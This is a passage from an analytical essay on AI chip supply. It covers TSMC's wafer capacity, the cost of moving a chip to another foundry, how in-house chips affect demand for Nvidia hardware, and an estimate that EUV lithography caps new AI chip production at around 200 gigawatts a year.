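TSMC therefore has to rely mainly on its existing factories for more N3 wafers in 2027. It can raise productivity, use N7 and N5 lines for some of the N3 processing, and convert more N5 machines to N3. Raising the output of the N3 lines by 5% would provide 100,000 more wafers a year, which is more than the new factories would add in 2027. Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's own factories had improved productivity by 1% or 2%, which on the N3 lines would equal 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a year. Conversion is less useful because it reduces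 N5 output and an N3 wafer needs more processing than an N5 wafer.

The planned expansion of N2 is probably TSMC's largest addition of advanced wafer capacity in 2027, but it will increase the supply of most AI chips only indirectly, by freeing N3 capacity as phone processors move to N2.

Several of TSMC's other plans can't increase supply in 2027. Its next process, A14, should reach volume production in 2028. In July TSMC committed another $100 billion to Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion, but Wei gave no schedule for the four or more additional factories. If TSMC approved a new site in October 2026, the site would start production between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output one to two years after that, based on the usual times Wei gives.

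### Why a design can't simply move to another foundry

AI chip companies can't shorten this wait by sending their existing designs to a foundry with spare machines, because engineers build a chip's layout from small standard circuits that fit one foundry's transistors. Another foundry's transistors differ in size and speed, so engineers have to lay out the chip again and check that every signal still arrives on time.

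The designer also needs new versions of the more specialised blocks, such as the connections to HBM and to other chips. It often licenses these from another company, which may not yet have made and tested them on the new process. The foundry then produces new masks and test chips, engineers correct any faults, and the foundry gradually improves the yield.

Wei estimates that moving to a new foundry takes about five years: two or three to learn the technology well enough to design an advanced chip for it, and one or two more to increase production. He said in July that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". TSMC benefits if customers believe that leaving is slow, and the five-year estimate probably applies to companies starting from scratch with a foundry, since those that already know its process can move faster.

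Some companies have used two foundries for the same chip. In 2015 both Samsung and TSMC made Apple's A9 phone processor, but Apple had to prepare two layouts of slightly different sizes. Changing foundries is easier between generations, when the designer needs a new layout anyway.

When a company moves a chip to another foundry, the delay can cost more than the new design. Suppose the company would make a profit of 10,000 dollars on each of 100,000 chips a quarter. A six-month delay would cost it 2 billion dollars in profit, four times the 500 million that designing one version of a large chip can cost. Lower yields can also make the new foundry's spare capacity less valuable than it looks. At a yield of 50% instead of 70%, the company needs 40% more wafers for the same number of chips.

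### Samsung and Intel

Samsung is currently the most important alternative to TSMC for AI dies. It makes the LPU inference processor that Nvidia acquired through its deal with Groq. An analyst on TSMC's April call suggested that this could be the Samsung foundry's first real success in AI. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation of the LPU, so Samsung may not keep the business for long.

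Tesla is another large Samsung customer. In July 2025 Samsung announced a $16.5 billion contract that runs until 2033, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said it was for Tesla's AI6 chip. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, compared with the roughly $176 billion in revenue that TSMC expects for 2026. Musk has said Tesla may buy much more.

High memory prices have given Samsung plenty of money to expand. But its 4-nanometre lines make both LPUs and the base dies for its own HBM4. If those lines are full, making more LPUs would mean making less HBM unless Samsung builds more capacity.

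In 2025, Intel started production on its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's N2, and used it first for its own laptop processors. Nvidia and Apple came up on TSMC's January call as possible partners for Intel's foundry, but a partnership would not necessarily include orders for AI dies.

Intel faces a harder version of the newsvendor problem than TSMC, which has to guess how much its existing customers will buy. Intel has to build before it knows whether it will have any large customers. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might abandon its next process, 14A, if it couldn't win a major outside customer. But customers are reluctant to design a chip for a process that might never reach production. Government support can pay for factories, though it can't provide the years of test chips and production experience that customers look for.

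TSMC takes both companies seriously. On a call in April, Wei described Intel as a "formidable" competitor. When an analyst asked whether tight capacity was driving customers away, Wei didn't deny it and answered that new factories take two to three years. Every order that moves to an idle line at Samsung or Intel adds to the world's supply of AI compute and increases the pressure on TSMC to build. But a company that started designing for an unfamiliar process in 2026 probably wouldn't get large volumes before 2029.

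### Terafab

Musk wants to build his own chip factory complex, Terafab, in Texas. *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* (黃, 2026) describes it as a joint project of Tesla and his space company SpaceX to make chips in very large numbers for AI and self-driving cars.

If Terafab kept to the construction times that Wei gives for TSMC, a factory begun in spring 2026 would start production between spring 2028 and spring 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. This schedule also requires a working manufacturing process, which neither Tesla nor SpaceX has. Wei says TSMC itself takes five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it to high volume, so Terafab would need to license a process or bring in an experienced foundry.

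TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing the project and had sent teams to evaluate sites in Texas. Musk and TSMC disagree about who would run the factory. Musk wrote that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*). Wei was open to various forms of ownership but insisted that TSMC must operate any factory it takes part in. The two sides had not agreed by mid-October.

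A lease could suit both sides. If Musk's companies paid for the building, TSMC would lose less if demand fell, much as it would with a customer's deposit. TSMC could also save some construction time. It would still have to obtain the machines, including EUV tools that its other factories also need, and then spend a year or two increasing production. If those machines would otherwise have gone to Arizona or Tainan, Terafab would change where TSMC makes wafers without increasing the total number it makes.

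## What in-house chips do to demand for Nvidia hardware

When Google or Amazon installs its own chip, Nvidia may lose a sale. But if Nvidia has already sold everything it can make, the in-house chip serves demand that Nvidia couldn't have met. Making the chip can also reduce Nvidia's output by using wafers, packaging or memory that Nvidia would have bought. These effects can happen at once, and Nvidia's revenue doesn't show how large each one is.

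### Why a shortage hides lost customers

Suppose customers want *D* units of computing power and in-house chips provide *C* of them, which leaves *D* − *C* for Nvidia. Nvidia has suppliers for *S* units, but the in-house chips use up the inputs for *T* of these. Nvidia's sales are then

$$\text{sales} = \min(D - C,\ S - T)$$

The table uses invented numbers. Customers want 140 units, and in-house chips provide either none or 30. Nvidia's suppliers can support 100 units during the shortage and 150 after it.

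| | Nvidia's sales during the shortage | Nvidia's sales after the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| No in-house chips | 100 | 140 |
| In-house chips with separate inputs | 100 | 110 |
| In-house chips that use the inputs for 20 Nvidia units | 80 | 110 |

If the in-house chips use separate inputs from Nvidia's, Nvidia loses no sales during the shortage, because customers still want 110 units and it can make only 100. Once supply catches up, it sells 30 fewer units than it would have without the in-house chips. The lost customers would also reduce its sales if demand fell. If the in-house chips share Nvidia's inputs, Nvidia sells 20 fewer units straight away, but only because it can't make them.

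Demand for Nvidia's hardware still exceeds supply. In August 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), although its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling (NVIDIA, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). The 70% figure reflects the supply Nvidia can get (Hsiao, *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, 2026). In November, Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75% (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026).

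If Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion. The difference between 75% growth from that level and a doubling is about $106 billion. Customers could move that much of their planned spending to other chips without reducing Nvidia's sales below what it expects. Google pays about a third as much for TPUs as Nvidia charges for the same computing power, so about $35 billion of TPUs beyond those already planned would be enough to replace that spending. The real gap may be smaller, because some customers probably ask for more than they need.

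### How Nvidia secured its supply

Nvidia had committed to buy $50.3 billion of components and manufacturing capacity as of October 2025, according to a copy of its filing on Boardroom Alpha. These commitments rose to $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes most of the July increase to memory. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports a total of $390 billion by October 2026. That is more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at the latest quarterly rate.

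Even so, Nvidia hadn't secured everything it needed. Of the July total, $87 billion was for fiscal 2028. If revenue grows by 75% and the gross margin is 72% to 73%, as Nvidia forecasts, the products it sells that year will cost it about $200 billion. It has kept adding contracts, including ones with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more of the substrates that sit under its chips.

Nvidia also has the largest allocations at TSMC. Epoch AI's packaging estimates for 2025 leave Nvidia with about 376,000 wafers, or 58% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. In the March podcast with Patel, the interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis figure of more than 70% for Nvidia's share of N3 wafers by 2027. That share presumably includes Nvidia's server processors and network chips, most of which are also moving to N3.

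A 70% share of N3 for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with the highest TPU forecasts. SemiAnalysis expects AI customers to take 86% of N3 in 2027, which would leave 16% for those other than Nvidia. If TSMC makes 2.4 million N3 wafers that year, a fifth more than its mid-2026 rate, 16% is about 384,000 wafers. At SemiAnalysis' rate of 13.7 TPUs per wafer, that is enough for 5.3 million TPUs, with nothing left for Trainium3. The forecast of 10 million TPUs reported by The Next Web would take about 730,000 wafers. Nvidia's share may well be below 70%, because TSMC has given Amazon more N3 capacity since March.

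### Why Google and Amazon ordered later

According to Patel, Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders much earlier than Google or Amazon did. TSMC also checked whether makers of circuit boards and memory could supply enough parts for the chips, and found that Nvidia had already reserved those parts. Google and Amazon had delays with some of their own chips, which made large orders harder to justify.

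Google also underestimated demand. Its Gemini models earned very little until late 2025. Patel says planned TPU production multiplied within about six weeks in the summer of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. When Gemini then became popular and Google wanted more TPUs for itself, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more for 2026. Patel inferred this from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and he describes it as his own narrative.

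Amazon had a further disadvantage because its Graviton server processors also use N3. Patel says TSMC would rather give wafers to Graviton than to Trainium because it expects steadier demand for ordinary processors.

Nvidia also has more to gain from ordering early, and the newsvendor formula shows roughly how much more. A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make and sells for about $37,500, so Nvidia loses $31,100 in profit for each chip it is short and at most $6,400 for each surplus chip. It should order enough to leave only a 17% chance of running short. Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood and, if it runs short, can buy the same computing power from Nvidia for about $34,500. Each missing chip therefore costs it $22,500, and it should accept a 35% chance of running short. Nvidia can also sell a surplus GPU to hundreds of other customers, while Google had few outside buyers for TPUs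 before 2026.

### Record sales to companies with their own chips

Nvidia's sales have doubled in a year. The table combines Nvidia's results with the split by customer type, which comes from its July commentary and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The split for October 2025 is calculated from the reported growth rates.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Largest cloud companies | Other data-centre customers | Gross margin |
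|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | about $35 billion | about $16 billion | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 74.8% |

Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies, several of which design their own chips, grew by about 70% over the year, while sales to other data-centre customers almost tripled. This could be an early sign that in-house chips are replacing GPUs, although the large companies also rent GPUs from smaller cloud companies, whose purchases Nvidia counts among those of its other customers. In the latest quarter, sales to the largest companies grew by 23%, compared with 18% for the other customers.

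Amazon hasn't cut back on GPUs either. In August, Nvidia announced that AWS would install another 2 million between that quarter and mid-2028, or about a million a year. That is at least as many GPUs a year as Amazon was getting before, since more than half of the 2.1 million AI chips it received in the year to spring 2026 were Trainium. Google Cloud and Microsoft are among the first customers for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. OpenAI has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's hardware, slightly more than the 10 gigawatts it plans to build with Broadcom.

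Some of this demand depends on Nvidia's own money. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories, and it expects laboratories it supports financially to account for about a quarter of its business next year. It will guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments for a site in Ohio. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's hardware for 20 years, with limited exceptions, so OpenAI can't fill it with its own chips. These orders are weaker evidence of a preference for GPUs than orders that customers could finance alone.

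Revenue also overstates how much new capacity Nvidia supplies. Nvidia says it earns about $25 billion per gigawatt of data centre with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. It could therefore lose more than a third of the gigawatts it supplies and still have the same revenue. If its sales moved entirely from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, revenue growth of 75% would take only 9% more gigawatts. (Each gigawatt would do far more computing, though.)

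### Nvidia's share of the market

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Its share of the AI accelerator market is commonly put at 86% to 90%. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2024 allow several ways of calculating Nvidia's share of the same sales.

| What the share counts | Nvidia's share |
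|---|---|
| Number of chips | 47% |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 61% |
| Value at estimated prices | 80% |
| Value, without Amazon's and Huawei's chips | 86% |

Nvidia's share is smallest when measured by number of chips, because Google and Amazon use many weaker ones. Its share by value is much larger because it charges more for the same computing power. Market estimates based on sales also tend to leave out Trainium, which Amazon doesn't sell, and may leave out Chinese chips.

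Recent revenue gives a similar result. In the quarter that ended around the start of August 2026, Nvidia had data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion and Broadcom sold $12.2 billion of custom chips. Nvidia's share of the combined total was 88%, although its figure includes networking equipment. When a customer replaces a $37,500 GPU with a few cheaper in-house chips, Nvidia loses much more revenue than Broadcom gains, so revenue shares understate the importance of in-house chips.

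Epoch AI's figure for computing power is also incomplete, because it leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's chips, which Epoch AI says are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. And because the figure covers chips installed over several years, it would change slowly if Nvidia started losing new orders.

### Why Nvidia could lose ground

Price is the main reason to expect Nvidia to lose sales. A company that buys enough chips can avoid most of Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips, and the savings grow as Nvidia earns more from each gigawatt.

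In-house chips are also becoming available to companies that can't design their own. Google sells TPUs to outside customers, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium from late 2027. An analyst on Nvidia's August call mentioned OpenAI's claim that its first chip, Jalapeño, is better than Blackwell.

Broadcom's forecast that its AI revenue will double in both 2027 and 2028 implies faster growth than Nvidia's. If custom chips keep their current share of the $115 billion Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027, they will bring in about $84 billion. At the prices Google pays, those chips would provide as much computing power as roughly $250 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, which is about a third of the revenue Nvidia expects for a similar period. But Nvidia's Rubin chips should narrow the price gap, and Broadcom's forecast depends on customers such as Anthropic raising the money.

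Nvidia can respond to in-house chips by cutting prices. To match the price of TPU computing power, it would have to sell a B200 for about $12,500, a third of the current price. A B200 costs $6,400 to manufacture, so the gross margin would be 49%. The actual margin would be lower, because the current price includes some server parts. In-house chips may therefore reduce Nvidia's profit on each GPU before they reduce the number it sells. Large customers can benefit even from a chip they rarely use, since a credible alternative helps them negotiate.

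### Why Nvidia could keep its customers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in August that many in-house chips only do inference for one cloud or one service, whereas customers can use Nvidia's for every stage of AI work and rent them in any cloud. His description of in-house chips fits Microsoft's Maia and OpenAI's chip reasonably well, but not the TPU or Trainium, which Anthropic also uses for training.

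Flexibility also makes GPUs easier to finance. If an AI company fails, another can take over its GPUs, so lenders risk less. A data centre full of chips that suit only one laboratory is worth much less if that laboratory fails. Nvidia doesn't run a large cloud service, which matters to governments and small cloud companies that don't want to depend on a competitor.

Nvidia's software makes it hard for customers to switch to other chips. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers write code that runs on its GPUs, and includes fast routines for common tasks such as multiplying matrices and exchanging data between chips. Most developers never use CUDA directly, because PyTorch calls these routines for them. A program that uses only standard PyTorch functions can move to a TPU or Trainium fairly easily. But many AI companies also write their own CUDA routines to make their models faster.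 Engineers have to rewrite these routines for a different chip, then check that the model still gives the same results and runs fast enough.

The cost of moving software off CUDA matters less to larger customers. Suppose the move takes 50 engineers a year at a million dollars each, and the new chips save 30% of the company's computing costs. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would recover the $50 million in about six days, while one that spends $10 million a year would need almost 17 years. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia's sales to smaller customers much better than its sales to Google, Amazon or Anthropic. This protection may weaken as AI coding tools make it cheaper to rewrite software.

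Data-centre customers other than the largest cloud companies brought in 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. Huang says these customers need a complete system designed by someone else, so they don't buy custom chips. But the 44% includes sales of GPUs that smaller clouds rent to large companies, so the share that CUDA protects is lower.

Nvidia also introduces new products every year. Patel says performance usually grows three to four times every two years, while the price grows 1.5 to 2 times. Customers therefore get 1.5 to 2.7 times the performance per dollar. That makes delays very damaging for a company with one design, but less so for Google, which announced its eighth generation only five months after Ironwood went on sale.

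Finally, Nvidia has booked much of the capacity that its competitors need. A customer who prefers TPUs can't switch to them if Google can't get them made. This protects Nvidia only while the shortage lasts, and large bookings become a burden if customers leave. By July, Nvidia had committed $88 billion for fiscal 2029. If demand for GPUs fell by then, Nvidia would probably cut prices rather than pay for memory it couldn't use.

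### AMD and the packaging forecast for 2027

AMD sells GPUs to many of the same customers as Nvidia but uses far less packaging. Epoch AI and JP Morgan estimate that it used 8% to 9% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall, according to Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. It attributes this to demand for processors for AI agents, so part of AMD's gain may come from server processors that don't compete with Nvidia's GPUs.

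A smaller share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity wouldn't necessarily mean fewer Nvidia GPUs. TSMC's reported plans imply that it can package about 1.2 million wafers in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. If Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 50%, its allocation would still grow from 720,000 wafers to about 1 million. Nvidia would get fewer wafers than in 2026 only if its share fell below about 36%.

### Signs that customers are leaving Nvidia

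Lower margins would be one sign that in-house chips are replacing GPUs, but only if Nvidia's costs were steady. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% this quarter and attributes the fall to memory prices. For every $100 of sales, its costs would rise from about $25 to $28.50. If memory makes up half of those costs, an increase of about 27% in the price Nvidia pays for it would explain the entire fall in margin. Nvidia also plans to raise its own prices in early 2027, which would be unlikely if it were losing many customers.

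Unsold chips would be more convincing evidence. Nvidia's inventory grew from $19.8 billion in October 2025 to $31.6 billion in July 2026, but its sales grew just as fast. In both months, it held about 1.3 times as much inventory as it used in a quarter. If inventory grew much faster than sales, or Nvidia gave up some of its capacity at TSMC, that would suggest weaker demand. But delays in finishing data centres could have the same effect, so we would also need to check whether orders for TPUs and Trainium kept growing.

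Cancelled orders would be the clearest sign of weaker demand for Nvidia hardware, but Nvidia might first offer customers better terms. Customers took an average of 60 days to pay in July, up from 45 in April. Nvidia attributes this to longer payment terms for some large orders, which work like a small discount. Rental prices are harder for Nvidia to influence. In March, Patel had seen AI laboratories agree to pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. A surplus of AI chips from any company would push these prices down.

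Google's GPU purchases would be the most direct test of whether in-house chips reduce demand for Nvidia hardware. Patel says TPUs are better for Google, but that it buys many GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs made. If so, Google should buy fewer GPUs for its own work once TSMC and the memory makers can supply more TPUs. It would still need some GPUs for cloud customers whose software runs on CUDA.

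## The estimate that lithography caps AI chips at 200 gigawatts a year

Once AI companies have taken all the advanced wafers that phone makers can give up, the supply of wafers for AI chips can grow only as fast as factories install new EUV tools. In his March 2026 podcast interview, Patel argued that ASML, the only maker of these tools, would become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He calculated that chipmakers could produce at most about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year by 2030, measured by the power that data centres full of those chips would need.

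### From one gigawatt to 200

Patel starts with the wafers needed to make the Rubin GPUs, their memory and the other chips around them for a one-gigawatt Nvidia data centre. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV. He estimates that all the wafers together need roughly 2 million EUV exposures, each of which prints one layer across a whole wafer.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
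|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| N5 | 6,000 | about 15 | 0.09 million |
| Memory | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.81 million |

Patel gave the wafer numbers, the 20 exposures for N3 and the total. The N5 figure comes from *Terafab: One Terawatt of Compute Per Year* (2026), in which a former ASML engineer estimated it for Nvidia's Blackwell process. The memory figure is the rest of the total. On these numbers, memory takes about 40% of the exposures.

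Patel assumes that an EUV tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year of 8,760 hours, it makes

$$75 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.9 \approx 590{,}000 \text{ exposures}$$

Two million exposures therefore take 3.4 tools, which he rounds up to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 tools already in factories and expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That makes about 700 tools, enough for 200 gigawatts a year at 3.5 tools per gigawatt.

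Patel acknowledged that phones and computers would use some of the tools, and said he was ignoring improvements in their speed for simplicity.

### Checking the inputs

The figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt is plausible but hard to verify. At SemiAnalysis' rate of 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, that many wafers would provide 352,000 GPUs. A gigawatt would give each GPU 2.8 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. This is consistent with the former ASML engineer's estimate that the GPU itself uses 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. But the wafers per gigawatt and the GPUs per wafer both come from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, so they aren't independent. If Nvidia gets more GPUs from each wafer, a gigawatt takes fewer wafers and the ceiling is higher.

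Twenty exposures is reasonable for N3, but newer chips will probably need more. ASML expects the number of EUV layers to rise at TSMC's A14 process and again at A10, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that memory makers are also using EUV for more layers.

The speed of 75 wafers an hour is the most doubtful input. ASML's main model in 2025, the NXE:3800E, can expose 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A commenter on the chip industry forum SemiWiki pointed out this difference and suggested that the true ceiling might be 400 to 500 gigawatts.

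Part of the gap may come from the dose, the amount of light energy the wafer's coating receives. ASML's rated speeds assume 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The commenter wondered whether TSMC uses twice as much, which would lengthen each exposure. But doubling the dose can at most halve the speed, because moving the wafer takes just as long. A 3800E would still expose at least 110 wafers an hour, and its predecessor at least 80. Patel's figure could be right for older tools running at a high dose, but it looks too low for a fleet in which more than half the tools will be new by 2030. Test wafers and waiting time could explain some of the remaining difference.

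The running time matters much less. The former ASML engineer assumes 85% instead of 90%, which would lower the ceiling by only 6%.

Patel's count of existing tools may be slightly low, since the engineer counts about 330 at the end of 2025. But a tool delivered during 2030 can work for at most part of that year. ASML assembles each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in pieces, then reassembles and tests it, which takes many months.

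The calculation also treats all EUV tools as interchangeable, although they belong to different companies. Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that the investment bank TD Cowen estimates TSMC could get 38 of the 88 tools ASML makes in 2027, or 43%. If TSMC owned 43% of all 700 tools, it would have about 300. Logic wafers need around 2.1 tools per gigawatt, so TSMC could supply about 145 gigawatts even if it made nothing but AI chips. To reach 200 gigawatts, AI companies would also need Samsung's and Intel's logic factories.

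### A low and a high estimate

The engineer calculates that a gigawatt requires only 0.43 tools, about an eighth of Patel's figure. The engineer assumes faster tools (220 wafers an hour), which accounts for a factor of 2.8 in the difference. The rest comes from a lower estimate of exposures, 700,000 per gigawatt, based on 25 Blackwell GPUs per wafer and a rough allowance for memory and other chips. But later in the same essay the engineer allows 80 to 160 tools for 50 to 100 gigawatts a year, or 1.6 per gigawatt, so 0.43 is probably too low.

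The next table varies all the main assumptions at once.

| | Low | Patel | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools working in 2030 | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Share used for AI | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Exposures per gigawatt | 2.4 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| New AI chips per year | about 75 GW | about 200 GW | about 440 GW |

The low case counts only the tools that Patel expected by the end of 2029 and assumes that newer processes need a fifth more exposures. The high case assumes that denser chips will draw more power per unit of silicon area, so each gigawatt will take fewer wafers. Rubin already draws at least 50% more power than the B200 with about the same processor area.

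Patel probably underestimates how fast lithography tools process wafers, and he certainly overestimates AI's share of the tools by assuming it gets all of them. These errors roughly cancel out. If each tool processes 150 wafers an hour and AI gets half of the tools, the ceiling is still about 200 gigawatts a year. His result is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but it isn't reliable to within a factor of two.

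### A ceiling on wafers, measured in watts

EUV tools limit how many wafers can be made each year, so the cap in gigawatts also depends on how much power each chip uses. If Nvidia halved Rubin's power use without changing its speed or size, the cap would fall from 200 to 100 gigawatts a year, but the chips made from those wafers would do the same amount of computing.

Computing power per wafer matters more when lithography is the limit, and it is growing quickly. A Rubin GPU performs about 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a B200 with about the same processor area. Two hundred gigawatts of Rubin GPUs would be about 70 million chips, or 620 million H100-equivalents. If designers doubled the computing power of each wafer by 2030, the same number of wafers would provide 1.2 billion H100-equivalents.

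Estimates of computing power per watt can mislead because they often compare different number formats. The former ASML engineer calculates that computing power per watt rose at least 15-fold from the H100 to Rubin, but attributes about half of that to a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. When both chips are compared at 8-bit speeds, the gain is about threefold, which is still large for four years. Better AI software could also get more useful work from the same operations.

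### Why ASML can't expand quickly

ASML depends on suppliers that cannot easily expand either. Its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light source. Lasers from the German company Trumpf hit droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the tool uses mirrors made by Carl Zeiss, another German company. If one of them were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be less than a millimetre tall.

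Patel estimates that each tool needs about 18 mirrors and similar optical parts, so making 100 tools a year takes around 1,800. Zeiss makes these parts partly by hand, with specialists who train for years. Two stages in each tool move the wafer and the patterned mask in opposite directions at high acceleration. They must align each layer with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Patel's figure of more than 10,000 may also include the suppliers' own suppliers. If one important part is late, ASML can't finish the tool.

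Money can help to some extent. According to longform.social, ASML had lent Zeiss 1.9 billion euros by the end of 2025 to finance its expansion, 470 million more than a year earlier. But Zeiss still has to build workshops and train people before it can make more mirrors.

Patel thinks caution is also a large part of the problem. Nvidia plans for slightly less computing power than AI laboratories want, and each company further down the chain cuts the number again. These companies remember earlier slumps, and ASML's history gives them a reason to be careful. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* describes ASML's 2022 plan to have capacity for 90 EUV tools a year by 2025. ASML delivered 48 in 2025, by the former engineer's count. A supplier that had prepared for 90 would have had almost half of its capacity idle.

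That history also weakens the case for a fixed technical limit. If ASML thought in 2022 that it could reach 90 tools in three years, its low output in 2025 was probably due partly to weak orders and not only to the difficulty of making mirrors.

### ASML's plans in 2026

ASML's expansion plans already exceed Patel's forecast for the end of the decade. In July 2026, ASML (2026) announced that it could make about 65 standard EUV tools that year, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. Those increases would raise capacity to about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*.

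In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", as quoted in Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is looking for ways to expand by more than 30% in 2028.

If ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028 on, the engineer's count of 330 existing tools would grow to 700 by the end of 2029 and 810 by the end of 2030. The higher production roughly makes up for the time it takes to install new tools, so about 700 should be usable throughout 2030 if customers keep all their old ones.

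Some ASML customers have asked about ordering tools for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that these inquiries aren't sales and that forecasts can change before delivery. ASML has to hire staff and order parts long before customers pay for the tools, so it faces the same kind of risk as TSMC when it builds a factory.

Improving existing tools is faster than making new ones. ASML earned 3.3 billion euros from service and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026. It is also developing the 3800F, a successor to the 3800E, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. The former ASML engineer writes that a light source twice as powerful as today's could raise the speed to about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. If upgrades made 700 tools 20% faster on average, they would add as much capacity as 140 new tools, more than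 ASML plans to make in 2028.

### Higher prices and older factories

A gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about 50 billion dollars, and Patel values the 3.5 EUV tools needed for it at 1.2 billion. His figure may be too high, because heise online gives a price of 170 to 200 million euros for a standard tool, or 600 to 700 million euros for 3.5. Doubling the price of the tools would raise the cost of a gigawatt by less than 3%, so AI companies have a strong reason to finance ASML's suppliers or guarantee orders if lithography becomes the main limit.

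Patel says ASML has never raised its prices by more than it has improved its tools. Higher prices alone wouldn't produce more mirrors within a year, but they could pay for extra capacity by 2030. Within months of his interview, ASML decided to plan for more tools, which shows that supply does respond, though demand has grown faster.

AI companies could also use older factories. Many 7-nanometre processes rely on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools, which use longer-wavelength light. Factories can print finer patterns with these tools by splitting a layer across several exposures. The podcast's interviewer noted that Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, around a third as many as early Blackwell chips.

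Patel replied that the real difference is much larger. He says Blackwell is about 20 times faster than Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, on two Chinese AI models running at 100 tokens per second. Better links between chips and faster memory matter as well as arithmetic. But Hopper and Blackwell use the same family of manufacturing processes, so his example also shows how much designers can gain without a newer process. They could apply some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip.

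Such a chip would use more electricity for the same work and would still need memory, which accounts for 40% of the EUV exposures in Patel's calculation. Older factories could therefore only ease a shortage of EUV tools, and Patel accepts that companies may use them if computing power becomes valuable enough.

### When the limit might bind

Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, making the chips for it would take 70 tools, or about a quarter of those he counts. To go from 20 to 200 gigawatts, AI companies would have to quadruple their share of the tools while the total number more than doubled.

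Combined demand from AI companies could exceed 200 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, which is about a quarter of Patel's ceiling and which Patel considers compatible with it. But Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space, and Patel expects Anthropic and Google each to want about as much as OpenAI. Together, these figures add up to 256 gigawatts a year.

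The date when AI chip production reaches the lithography limit depends mainly on how fast demand grows and how fast the tools are. ASML's plans imply about 480 tools at the start of 2028. If half of them make AI chips, they can support 69 gigawatts that year at the speed Patel assumes. Installations that doubled every year from 20 gigawatts in 2026 would reach 80 in 2028, above that limit. If they grew by half each year, they wouldn't reach the limit until about 2030. If the tools were twice as fast as Patel assumes, even installations that doubled every year wouldn't reach it before 2030. Counting data centres outside the United States would bring all these dates forward, while a shortage of memory, electricity or factory space could keep production below the limit for longer.

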